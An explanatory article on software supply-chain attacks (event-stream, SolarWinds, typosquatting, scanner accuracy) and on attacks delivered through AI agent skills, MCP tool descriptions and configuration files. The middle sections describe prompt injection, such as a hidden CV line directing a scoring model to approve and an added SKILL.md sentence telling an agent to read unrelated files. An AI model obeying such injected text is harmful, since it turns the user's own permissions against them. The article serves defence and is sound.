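# Backdoored libraries and binaries in the software supply chain, and how attacks through AI agents differ

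## How software reaches a computer, and what AI agents add

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker alters software that victims trust and are going to install anyway, instead of breaking into each victim's computer. The altered software may be a library (code that other programs reuse), a compiled program or an official update. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because developers write only part of what they ship. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that open-source code can account for up to 98% of a codebase.

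Since late 2024, developers have also been installing add-ons for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or editing files, and many of its add-ons are mostly written text. Attackers now use these add-ons too, sometimes to deliver ordinary malware and sometimes in ways that have no counterpart in older software. Telling the two kinds of attack apart requires some knowledge of how ordinary software reaches a computer.

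### From source code to execution

A developer writes a small library that turns a date into readable text and keeps its source code in a repository, an archive that records every change. A build system turns the source into the files that users will run. The developer or the build system may then sign those files and upload them as a package, which is a named, versioned bundle of code. The package goes to a registry, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Another developer's package manager downloads and installs the package, and eventually that developer's program runs the date function.

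An attacker can get in at almost any point on this route. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting the route, lists the points in order, with a known case for most of them. The producer may be the attacker, as with SpySheriff, a malicious program that its makers offered as anti-spyware. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, a contractor with access to the repository added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. Attackers also broke into the server that held the source code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes.

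Software with clean source code can still be compromised at later steps, such as the build. An attacker published a version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, that was not built from its stated source code. In the SolarWinds case, attackers compromised the build platform so that each build added malicious behaviour to the product. Another attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file in the storage from which users of Codecov, a code-testing service, downloaded directly. A developer can also pick the wrong package. Someone once uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool.

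A code signature is a cryptographic mark showing who released a file and that the file has not changed since it was signed. If an attacker swaps the file after signing, the signature no longer matches. But signing does not detect malicious code added earlier, in the source or during the build, so that code is released with a genuine signature.

### Dependencies, and the moment code runs

Our date library might need a second package that holds the names of the months in many languages. That package is a dependency of the library, and it may have dependencies of its own. Direct dependencies are the packages that a program's developers list themselves, and the rest are transitive dependencies. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes this structure as "highly recursive". Each dependency has its own author, repository, build and registry account, all of which can be attacked. An attacker who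 wants to reach the users of a well-guarded program can therefore target an obscure package several levels beneath it.

Malicious code that sits on a disk does nothing until something runs it, and there are three moments at which that can happen.

The earliest is installation. Some packages contain an install script, which the package manager runs automatically, usually for an innocent purpose such as compiling a component for the user's machine. Python packages distributed as source code have a similar file, setup.py, which the installer runs. Pre-built Python packages run no code at this stage, and neither do Go packages, as Ladisa and colleagues found when they compared seven ecosystems.

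The next opportunity for malicious code to run is import, when a program loads the package. Python and JavaScript both execute a package's opening file at that moment, even if the program never uses anything in the package. The last opportunity is the call, when the program runs one of the package's functions. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023), a study of malicious packages on npm and PyPI, calls this the largest attack surface because the attacker can choose any function in the package. However, the attacker has to wait for the victim to use that function.

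Most known malicious packages start their attack at installation. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of such packages from several registries, 56% started at installation, 43% at run time and 1% in test routines. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4% of the 219 malicious packages its detector found on PyPI over three months acted at installation and 4.2% at import. Both papers cover only packages that were caught, though, and a payload (the part of an attack that does the harm) inside a rarely used function is more likely to be missed.

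For JavaScript, the easiest of these routes has recently been restricted. As late as March 2026, every direct and transitive dependency could run code during installation, although very few needed to (*npms defaults are bad*, 2026). In the essay's example, an attack on the package axios, the attacker first published a clean version of a new package, added the payload in a second version eighteen hours later, and then made a compromised release of axios depend on it. Anyone who installed that release also installed the new package, whose install script planted a remote-access program.

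The rival package managers pnpm and Bun already blocked dependencies' install scripts by default. npm followed in July 2026 with version 12, which GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). npm now runs these scripts only if the developer allows them, and by default it also blocks dependencies that come from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the developer reviews the packages that have scripts, approves the trusted ones, and saves the resulting list with the project. The change does not block code that runs when a package is imported or when one of its functions is called.

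### The main checks

Defenders have several ways to look at a package before or after it arrives, and each rests on different evidence.

The simplest check compares the names and version numbers in a project with a list of versions already reported as bad. Antivirus engines check the contents of new files for malware signatures, which are patterns characteristic of known malicious files. VirusTotal, a service that many registries and companies consult, combines the verdicts of about seventy such engines and of services that rate web addresses, according to Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) in *ClawHub Security Signals*.

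A static scanner checks files without running them. It might look for code that downloads and executes another program, or code that reads passwords, but harmless software does some of the same things. Programs often keep their keys and settings in environment variables, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that code may read these variables to configure itself or to steal from the user.

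Dynamic analysis gets around this by running the software in an isolated environment and watching what it does. Liu and colleagues ran suspicious agent add-ons in containers stocked with fake credentials, and recorded network traffic, file access and calls to the operating system. If the fake credentials left the container, that was strong evidence of theft. The method reveals only what the software does during the run, and their runs lasted at most 60 seconds.

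A code signature identifies who released a file. A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source and build process that produced the file. If an attacker builds a package from an altered copy of its official repository, the attestation names the copy, and a tool that compares the named source with the expected one rejects the package. This works only if the attacker cannot forge the attestation. Because an attacker may control the machine that runs the build, SLSA requires, from its second build level upwards, that a trusted part of the build platform generate the attestation.

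Even a sound attestation covers only one package, and its dependencies need their own. It also doesn't show what the code does, so a malicious producer can publish harmful code with a valid attestation.

### Skills, MCP servers and configuration files

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent program lets the model act on a computer. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the task is finished. At each step, the model's entire input is one long stretch of text called the context window.

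A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Agents load a skill in stages. At startup they read the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). They read the rest of SKILL.md when the skill seems relevant to a task, and open the scripts and reference documents only as needed.

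An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from November 2024. Before the standard existed, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with an outside service. Now the agent contains a client that can connect to any MCP server, such as one that gives access to a database or a documentation site. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), servers can supply data, prompt templates, and tools, which are functions the model can execute.

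Each tool comes with a tool description, which explains what the tool does and when to use it. This description matters more than documentation usually does because the model relies on it to decide when to use the tool. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any tool call. Security guidance for the Model Context Protocol advises treating tool descriptions as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its own principles.

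An agent configuration file sets an agent's standing instructions, tools or automatic commands. Coding agents commonly read such files from the project folder or the user's home directory and automatically apply their contents to every session. Some files contain hooks, which are entries that run a command when a set event occurs, such as the start of a session. The agent program runs the command directly, so the model doesn't control whether it runs.

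These arrangements are looser than the earlier ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. Plugins ran only on their providers' servers. A manifest fixed what each plugin could do, and each had to pass a review before publication. MCP dropped the mandatory review and allowed servers to run on the user's own machine. Skills then replaced the formal interface with prose. Li and colleagues describe this as trading constraint for expressiveness. The looser designs responded to problems with plugins, which were hard to write, could not express complicated procedures, and attracted few developers or users.

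### Why text can act as an instruction

In conventional software, engineers can separate data from instructions and have the machine enforce the separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses databases as the comparison. Many websites once pasted visitors' input into commands written in SQL, the language of databases. An attacker could type a fragment of SQL into a form, and the database would execute it. Parameterised queries solved the problem by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

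A language model has no such separate channels. It receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one from all of them, whoever wrote them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score job applications. Without needing access to that system, one applicant hides a line in a CV directing the model to approve the application.

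Developers can make such attacks harder by training models to give priority to the developer's instructions, or by marking outside text as data. David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and thinks it quite possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". This is a judgement about current models, not a proof. Because of it, he sensibly advises developers to assume that somebody will fool the model, and to use fixed rules outside it to limit what it can then do.

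Skills make the problem worse in one respect, because SKILL.md consists of instructions that the user installed for the agent to follow. The model should treat the CV as data and ignore any orders in it, but a defence that taught the model to disregard instructions in skills would make skills useless. Li and colleagues therefore treat injection through skills as a harder class of attack than injection through documents.

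MCP falls between the two. The model calls tools through defined parameters, which restrict the form of what it sends. However, *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skill files, notes that the agent adds the server's response to the context window, where the model can treat it as instructions even though the protocol treats it as data.

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions, which are usually the user's own. An agent on a developer's laptop can typically read the files the developer can read and use the keys stored there. Security engineers call a program with high privileges a "confused deputy" when it makes a request on behalf of someone with lower privileges. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies.

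Asking users to approve a skill protects them less than one might expect, because a single approval can give the skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. In December 2025 researchers demonstrated a skill that used this permission to deliver working ransomware.

Packages can have as much access as skills, since an install script also runs with the user's permissions and needs no further approval once it starts. Skills do not always get full access, either. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which has since added isolation modes. Li and colleagues see the deeper problem in the skill format, which does not require a skill to declare what it needs. As a result, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell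 whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough.

### One function, delivered twice

To see how the two forms of delivery differ, suppose the date library's author publishes the same few lines of JavaScript first as an npm package and then as a skill.

| Form | What arrives | What interprets it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | package.json: name, version, dependencies | npm | At installation |
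| Package | index.js: the date function | Node.js, which runs JavaScript | Opening code at import; the function when a program calls it |
| Skill | SKILL.md: name and description | The model | From the start of each session |
| Skill | SKILL.md: instructions | The model | When the agent activates the skill |
| Skill | scripts/format-date.js: the date function | Node.js, on the agent's command | When the agent runs it |
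| Skill | references/styles.md: date styles by country | The model | When the agent opens it |

Installing the package copies two files to the disk but runs no code, because the package has no install script. When a developer's program later imports the package and passes 2026-10-07 to its function, the function returns "7 October 2026". It returns the same text for the same input every time, and a reviewer can see everything the package can do by reading index.js.

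With the skill, no program calls the function. When a user asks the agent to draft a letter with the date in British style, the request matches the description already in the context window, so the agent loads the instructions for running the script and putting the result at the top of the letter. The agent will probably follow them, but it might write the date without running the script, because the instructions are prose and the model's response to prose varies. The description is in the context window even in sessions where nobody mentions a date.

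A reviewer therefore has to read SKILL.md as carefully as index.js, which reviewers are not used to doing. In one of SLSA's examples, a team requires two people to review every change except changes to documentation, which it identifies by the .md extension. An attacker avoids the review by naming a program help.md. An attacker who targets a skill doesn't need to disguise a program, because the agent follows the instructions in the .md file.

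The usual checks only partly carry over. A signature or an attestation can show where SKILL.md came from and whether anyone has changed it, but not what an agent will do after reading it. Pattern-matching helps much less with the prose than with the scripts, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways. Registries have therefore begun to add semantic scanners, which use a language model to judge what instructions or code mean. These scanners may also be open to manipulation, because the model reads text that an attacker may have written.

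### Malicious code in agent software, and malicious text for agents

An attacker who wants the credentials of someone who uses an agent can put malicious code into a package on which an MCP server depends. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists this method along with hijacked maintainer accounts, look-alike names and compromised builds, all of which work against any kind of software. The computer executes the malicious code even if the model never reads it. This is a conventional supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in a library, binary, build or update that the victim trusts. The damage may spread further than usual, since a compromised server affects every agent that connects to it.

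An agentic supply-chain attack comes through something the agent reads or acts on, such as a skill, a tool description or a configuration file. In the date skill, an attacker could leave the script untouched and add a sentence to SKILL.md that tells the agent to read files unrelated to dates. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) traces such attacks to the way skills mix natural language with program code, which traditional packages do not do.

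Some attacks are hard to classify as conventional or agentic. Liu and colleagues divide attacks through skills into code-level attacks, in the bundled scripts, and instruction-level attacks, in SKILL.md. They describe a skill presented as a calculator whose script opened a connection giving the attacker control of the machine. That payload was ordinary malware, which a code scanner has a fair chance of recognising. The attack is still agentic, because the script came in a skill and the agent would run it when using the skill. A malicious hook in a configuration file also counts as agentic, although the model plays no part in running it. An attack can also start as conventional and become agentic. Once a malicious package is running on a developer's machine, it can write new instructions into the agent's configuration file, which the agent will read at the start of its next session.

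## event-stream, 2018, and the ordinary malicious package

In 2018 an attacker asked the author of event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, for the right to publish it, and he agreed. The library helps programs handle data that arrives piece by piece, such as the contents of a large file. The author, Dominic Tarr, first released it in 2011 and had long since stopped using it. Szulik (2018), in *Event-stream*, counted 11 changes to the project in the three years before the takeover, although it still had nearly two million downloads a week. The security company Snyk, in *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), reported that 3,931 other packages used it.

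### The handover

On 5 August 2018 someone using the name Antonio Macias published a small, harmless package called flatmap-stream on npm. It provided a function that a user had requested for event-stream three years earlier. Tarr had said in the public discussion of that request that he would accept a contribution. Snyk speculates that the attacker found this discussion and planned the attack around it.

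A user called right9ctrl then emailed Tarr and offered to maintain event-stream. "So I gave it to him", Tarr wrote in a comment reproduced in *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018). In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr explained that he had shared publishing rights before, as many npm developers did, and that right9ctrl had seemed to be trying to help. He added that a maintainer who no longer enjoys the work gets nothing from a popular package except responsibility.

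The new maintainer, right9ctrl, began with a few routine changes and released version 3.3.5 on 5 September. Four days later right9ctrl added flatmap-stream, which was still harmless, as a dependency and released version 3.3.6. On 16 September right9ctrl removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0. The malicious code appeared only on 5 October, in version 0.1.1 of flatmap-stream.

This sequence worked because JavaScript projects usually accept a range of versions for each dependency. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) found that many projects accepted event-stream 3.3.5 or any later version below 4.0.0, so they updated to 3.3.6 automatically. Version 3.3.6 accepted a range of flatmap-stream versions that included 0.1.1, so the attacker could deliver the payload without changing event-stream again. Anyone who inspected the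 latest event-stream source in October would have found no mention of flatmap-stream, while projects that stayed below 4.0.0 were still installing it. Attackers have since used the same delay with agent skills, altering them after they have gained users.

### The published file and its one target

GitHub displays a project's source code, but npm distributes whatever files the publisher uploads, and nothing forced the two to match. The malicious code was only in the npm copy. Chris Lamb, a developer of the Debian operating system, relayed the news site LWN's observation that the npm package contained a file missing from the GitHub repository. The code was also minified, meaning a tool had removed comments and spacing and shortened names. Developers routinely do this to make files smaller, so an unreadable file did not look unusual.

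The attack had three stages. The first ran when a program imported flatmap-stream. It read encrypted data from a file disguised as test material and tried to decrypt it, using the description of the project that had loaded the package as the key. The only description that worked was "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", which belonged to Copay, a wallet app from BitPay. In any other project the decryption failed and the code ignored the error. A GitHub user called maths22 eventually found the key by trying the descriptions of many npm packages.

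The second stage checked whether Copay's developers were building a release for phones or desktop computers. If so, it inserted the third stage into a barcode library that Copay also used, and hid the change. The third stage ran inside the finished app on customers' devices. It looked for wallets holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys, which give control of the money, to a server in Malaysia. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code took account data only from these wallets, but Arvanitis and colleagues conclude from the code that it sent account data whatever the balance and applied the threshold only to the keys.

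BitPay first said that no affected build had reached the public, then confirmed that Copay versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code. The company's BitPay app also contained it but was not vulnerable, according to SC Magazine's *Hacker takes over JavaScript library, injects malware to steal Bitcoin*. It is unclear how much the attacker stole. Arvanitis and colleagues write that the attack directly affected several users but give no amounts.

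### Discovery through a warning message

On 29 October a developer, Jayden Seric, reported an odd warning from nodemon, a tool that restarts a program whenever its files change. The warning was about code that called an outdated decryption function. That code was the first stage of the attack, which attempted decryption in unrelated projects as well as in Copay. On 20 November another developer, Ayrton Sparling, suspected an attack and reported it on event-stream's public page.

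npm removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 on 26 November, the day the story spread on social media. The malicious version had been available for 52 days. npm dates its own first notice to that morning, six days after Sparling's public report. Tarr could not have removed the release himself, because he no longer had publishing rights. Without the warning message, Snyk believes, the package would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time.

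Snyk's first report, *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*, counts 8 million downloads over two and a half months of undetected activity, but flatmap-stream was still harmless for almost four weeks of that period, in September and early October. A security group of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation roughly estimated over 12 million downloads in *The event-stream vulnerability*. Neither figure is a good measure of the number of victims, since the payload did nothing outside Copay.

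### Three other routes into a registry

The foundation's security group classifies event-stream as a malicious-maintainer attack. Attackers more often use methods that require less patience, either tricking a developer into installing the wrong package or taking over the legitimate one.

In typosquatting, an attacker gives a malicious package a look-alike name, one that differs from a well-known package's name by a letter or two. A developer who mistypes the name or doesn't notice the difference installs the attacker's package, and its install script runs. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) follows one such package, colorsapi, which imitates the Python package colorapi. The researchers installed it on a monitored Windows machine, where its setup.py file downloaded an image with program code hidden inside.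 That code opened a connection through which the researchers, playing the attacker, searched the machine and copied data out. The whole attack took 116 minutes. An attacker can publish the same payload under many names, so one piece of malware produces a long list of malicious packages.

Dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan made widely known in 2021, works even when nobody mistypes a package name. Many companies keep private packages on an internal registry, under names that nobody has claimed on the public one. An attacker who learns such a name publishes a package under it on npm or PyPI with a high version number. If the company's package manager searches both registries and prefers the newest version, it downloads the attacker's package. The company can prevent this by configuring the package manager to fetch internal names only from the internal registry.

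In an account takeover, the attacker steals a maintainer's password or access token, for example with a fake login page, and uses it to publish a malicious version of a package that people already use. Projects that accept a range of versions install it as a normal update, as they did with event-stream. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 hijackings of ua-parser-js, coa and rc as attacks that affected thousands of projects. Some malware now spreads itself this way, stealing publishing credentials from each victim and using them to infect that victim's packages, as in the TanStack attack of 2026.

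### What most malicious packages have in common

event-stream is famous partly because it was so elaborate. To see what ordinary attackers do, Tan and colleagues analysed 16,272 malicious packages that the Open Source Security Foundation had catalogued through 2025, from npm, PyPI and the registries for the languages Ruby and Rust. They used the written description of each package to record, among other things, what triggered the attack and how the attacker concealed it.

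The attack started at installation in 15,583 packages, or 95.8% of the collection. Only about 40% of the packages had any recorded concealment. Of these, about 85% used Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which anyone can reverse without a key. More inventive methods were rare. For example, 0.4% of the packages with recorded concealment hid code in images, as colorsapi did.

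These habits help scanners. A scanner can focus mainly on the few places that hold install-time code, such as the scripts section of an npm package's package.json file or a Python package's setup.py. In dynamic analysis, installing the package will usually trigger the payload, so the scanner doesn't need to identify which function contains it. Base64 gives little protection because the scanner can decode it, and a long encoded string beside a command that executes it is suspicious even before decoding. When attackers reuse a payload under many package names, one malware signature can catch all the copies.

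Malicious packages on npm alone are less uniform. Guo and colleagues examined 6,420 malicious versions of npm packages and found malicious install scripts in 72.2% of them. Their count is stricter because it includes a script only if they confirmed that the script itself was malicious. They found no concealment in 80.3% of the versions. Encoding such as Base64 was common in the older packages but appeared in only 2.3% of those from 2024 and 2025. Across the whole period, the most common disguise was scrambling names and text within the code. Guo and colleagues attribute the general lack of disguise to npm not scanning packages before publication, which lets simple attacks keep working.

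Like the earlier counts, both datasets leave out packages that nobody caught. They also largely predate npm's July 2026 restriction on install scripts. That restriction gives attackers a reason to run their payloads when a package is imported, as the event-stream attack did, so the most useful pattern in the data, that payloads tend to run at install, may weaken.

### How scanners decide, and how often they are wrong

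Harmless and malicious programs can call the same functions, so Guo and colleagues distinguish between a program's capability (what its code can do) and its intent (what the code is for). A scanner can detect capability fairly easily, but it has to infer intent.

Their study compared 11 tools on the 6,420 malicious versions, which came from 4,286 packages, and on 7,288 harmless ones. They gathered the malicious packages from earlier research collections and security advisories, and recovered many from mirrors (copies of the registry) because npm deletes such packages. Three experts reviewed the collection and discarded 1,367 entries they did not consider malicious. The experts looked at the parts of the code that two of the tested tools, GuardDog and OSSGadget, had flagged, which may have given those tools an advantage. The harmless packages were among the most downloaded on npm. These tend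 to be large and varied, and they cause more false alarms than randomly chosen packages.

The table gives the results for a selection of the tools. The approximate false-alarm counts are calculated from the published detection and precision rates.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious packages caught | False alarms among 7,288 harmless packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of a list of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 6,234 |
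| Packj, dynamic mode | Runs the package and records what it does | 95.5% | 4,656 |
| OSSGadget | Searches for suspicious patterns in the text | 91.6% | about 5,780 |
| GuardDog | Traces sensitive data to the network and checks install scripts | 89.9% | about 180 |
| GENIE | Requires several kinds of system data to reach one destination | 46.1% | about 7 |
| SAP, decision tree | Compares statistical features with those of earlier malware | 65.6% | about 5 |
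| SocketAI | Asks a language model to judge the code and then criticise its own verdict | 44.4% | about 52 |
| IntelGuard | Gives a language model similar known cases to compare | 93.8% | 108 |

Packj in static mode catches nearly all the malware because it flags packages for what their code could do, but it also flags 86% of the harmless packages. OSSGadget has a similar problem, and many of its false alarms come from the names of download programs in README files and comments, which never run. GENIE flags a package only when it finds strong evidence of theft, so it misses more than half of the malware.

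GuardDog does better by looking for a connection between two actions. Reading the computer's name and contacting a server are each harmless alone, but code that sends the name to the server is more suspicious. GuardDog also keeps a list of legitimate install scripts, which reduces false alarms. Even so, it depends heavily on the habits of ordinary attackers. Two of its 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious web addresses, produce over 90% of its detections.

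IntelGuard caught more than twice as many malicious packages as SocketAI, although both tools used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard retrieves examples from a knowledge base built from over 8,000 threat reports, and the model compares the new code with them. SocketAI instead instructs the model to challenge its earlier findings, which often leads it to reject correct ones. But Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from a research paper, so the result may understate what Socket's commercial scanner can do.

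Tools that learn from past malware can also become outdated. SAP's decision tree caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The newer malware was shorter and plainer rather than more sophisticated, which made it look more like harmless packages.

Almost half of the packages in this test were malicious, so the test understates how much trouble false alarms would cause in practice. If 10 of every 10,000 new packages on a registry were malicious, GuardDog would catch nine of them and raise about 250 false alarms at the rates in the table. There might be fewer false alarms in reality, since most new packages are smaller than the popular ones in the test, but a person would still have to sort through many harmless packages to find the nine. Guo and colleagues recommend running a fast tool such as GuardDog on every package and sending only the flagged ones to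 a language model.

### What these tools would have seen in event-stream

A scanner looking for malicious install scripts would have found nothing in flatmap-stream, because the attack began when the package was imported. It would also have correctly passed flatmap-stream's first version and event-stream's own code, since neither was malicious.

A static scanner could have found long strings of encoded data in the published malicious package, along with code that ran decrypted text as a program. Arvanitis and colleagues nevertheless doubt that static analysis alone would have detected the attack, because the later stages were encrypted and because developers usually run such analysis on the source repository, which did not contain the malicious code. The npm scanners avoid the second problem by examining the published package. OSSGadget is broad enough that it might well have flagged flatmap-stream,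 but it also flags about four in five popular harmless packages, so the alert would have been weak evidence of an attack. GuardDog might have missed it altogether, since in Guo and colleagues' test it caught only 7% of the packages that assembled and ran code in this way.

A static scanner could not have decrypted the theft code from the package alone, because the key was in Copay's description. Under dynamic analysis in an ordinary test environment, the decryption would have failed and no data would have left the machine. Packages that check their surroundings before acting were among the hardest to detect for the tools that Guo and colleagues tested, which on average caught about half of them at best. A test on a recent version of Node.js might still have produced the same warning that puzzled Seric.

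Comparing the npm package with its GitHub repository would have revealed the discrepancy. At least one research tool, LastJSMile, looks for files that are in a package but not in its source. Its code is not public, and Guo and colleagues did not test it. The comparison also produces false alarms, because many developers publish minified files without keeping them in the repository.

Lists of known bad versions helped only after the attack was discovered. Microsoft blocked the packages in Azure DevOps in response to npm's advisory of 26 November (*Blocking malicious versions of event-stream and flatmap-stream packages*). Pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version or file hash, would have stopped the automatic update, but Arvanitis and colleagues think it would only have delayed the attack, since Copay's developers might later have updated by hand. They have more confidence in sandboxing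 each library. flatmap-stream only had to transform data in memory, so a sandbox could have denied it access to files without breaking anything, which would have prevented the attack from altering the barcode library.

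## SolarWinds, 2020: a backdoor inserted during the build

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued that reading a program's source code is not enough to establish that the program is safe. A compiler translates the source into instructions that a machine can run, and a compromised compiler can add instructions that appear in no source file. In 2020 attackers achieved much the same result by a simpler method at SolarWinds, a Texas company. Many US federal agencies used its Orion software to monitor computer networks.

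### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) built his attack from a harmless puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also carry and copy any amount of extra material.

He then turned to the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so that each version translates the next. C programmers write \v for a character called the vertical tab. Suppose the compiler does not yet support this. A programmer adds a line to the compiler's source defining \v as character number 11, compiles the source and installs the result. The programmer can then change the line to define \v as \v. This circular definition works because the installed compiler already contains the number. Every later version of the compiler will also contain the number, even though it no longer appears in the source.

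Thompson hid a backdoor in the same way. He changed the compiler so that when it compiled Unix's login program, the program would also accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. From then on, compiling the clean compiler source produced a compromised compiler, which added the backdoor to the login program even though that program's source was also clean.

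Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", but almost nobody can avoid using such code. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) point out in *Reproducible Builds* that most people install programs that somebody else compiled, even when the source code is public.

### Getting into SolarWinds

The attackers had broken into SolarWinds by about January 2019. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that they had access to its development environment and internal systems, including email, for at least nine months before October 2019. Many accounts date the break-in to September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) specifies 4 September. The September date comes from SolarWinds' earlier *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, which gave it as the earliest suspicious activity found so far.

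SolarWinds never established how the attackers got into its network. The company ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. The most likely remaining explanations were that the attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or tricked an employee.

In October 2019 SolarWinds shipped a version of Orion containing small changes that the attackers had inserted as a test, apparently to see whether they could get code into a build undetected. The changes did not include the backdoor, and nobody noticed them. The test injections continued through November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*.

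### SUNSPOT on the build server

The attackers inserted the real backdoor with a program that investigators named SUNSPOT, which ran on a server where SolarWinds compiled Orion. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, dates the recovered copy to 20 February 2020 in its analysis, *SUNSPOT*.

SUNSPOT started whenever the server did. Every second, it searched the running programs for MSBuild, the Microsoft tool that manages such builds. When it found one, it read the tool's memory to determine which project the tool was building. If the project was Orion, SUNSPOT saved a copy of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced the original with a backdoored version before the compiler read the file. After MSBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the saved copy.

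The attackers took care not to break the build, because a failure would have led SolarWinds' developers to investigate. SUNSPOT replaced InventoryManager.cs only after checking that it was exactly the version they had prepared for. The inserted code switched off compiler warnings around itself, which kept warnings about it out of the build logs. The attackers could also signal SUNSPOT to stop, and it would finish any replacement in progress before exiting. Killing the program outright might have left an altered source file behind.

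The attackers modified the library's source code only in the copy on the build server, and only while a build was running. SolarWinds found no changes to its source repository. The security company ReversingLabs had already concluded, before anyone found SUNSPOT, that the attackers modified the source code directly, as The Hacker News (2020) reported.

SUNSPOT replaced a source file during the build and left the compiler unchanged. This made the attack easier to carry out than Thompson's, but also easier to expose. If SolarWinds had compiled the same source with the same compiler on an uninfected machine, it would have produced a clean copy of Orion. Recompiling this way would not have removed Thompson's backdoor, because it was in the compiler.

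### SUNBURST in the official update

The backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST, was now part of one of Orion's library files. SolarWinds signed that file on 24 March 2020 and put it on its update site, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). Customers could download affected updates until early June. Administrators installed them like any other update, and Orion loaded the library when it started.

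SUNBURST first checked that it was running inside Orion, then waited 12 to 14 days. It then checked that the computer belonged to an organisation's network and looked for antivirus and analysis tools. It postponed its work if it found certain programs, and disabled some security services.

If these checks raised no problem, SUNBURST looked up an internet address that contained an encoded form of the organisation's internal network name. The attackers received these lookups and controlled the replies, so they could see who had installed the update and choose how SUNBURST behaved at each organisation. Some replies made it shut down permanently, while others directed it to a server from which the attackers could list and copy files, run programs and restart the infected machine. SUNBURST disguised this traffic as that of the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate SolarWinds service.

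On the networks that interested them, the attackers installed further tools and moved from machine to machine with stolen credentials. FireEye found that they often removed their backdoors once they could log in like ordinary users. They also replaced a legitimate program with their own, ran it, and then restored the original, much as they had done with Orion's source file.

In June 2020 the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. Customers who had already installed an affected update still had the backdoor.

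### 18,000 downloads, fewer than 100 victims

About 33,000 of SolarWinds' more than 300,000 customers used Orion. In December 2020, SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 of these Orion customers might have installed an affected version, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. SolarWinds later explained that the figure came from download records. Some of the customers counted never installed the update, and others ran Orion on servers with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not reach the attackers. The figure is therefore not a count of hacked organisations, although news reports often presented it as one.

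SolarWinds estimated that the attackers actually hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. It based this on a sample of the address lookups, which suggested that very few of the affected servers went on to communicate with the attackers' server. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, but it said its estimate was consistent with those of US government bodies and other researchers.

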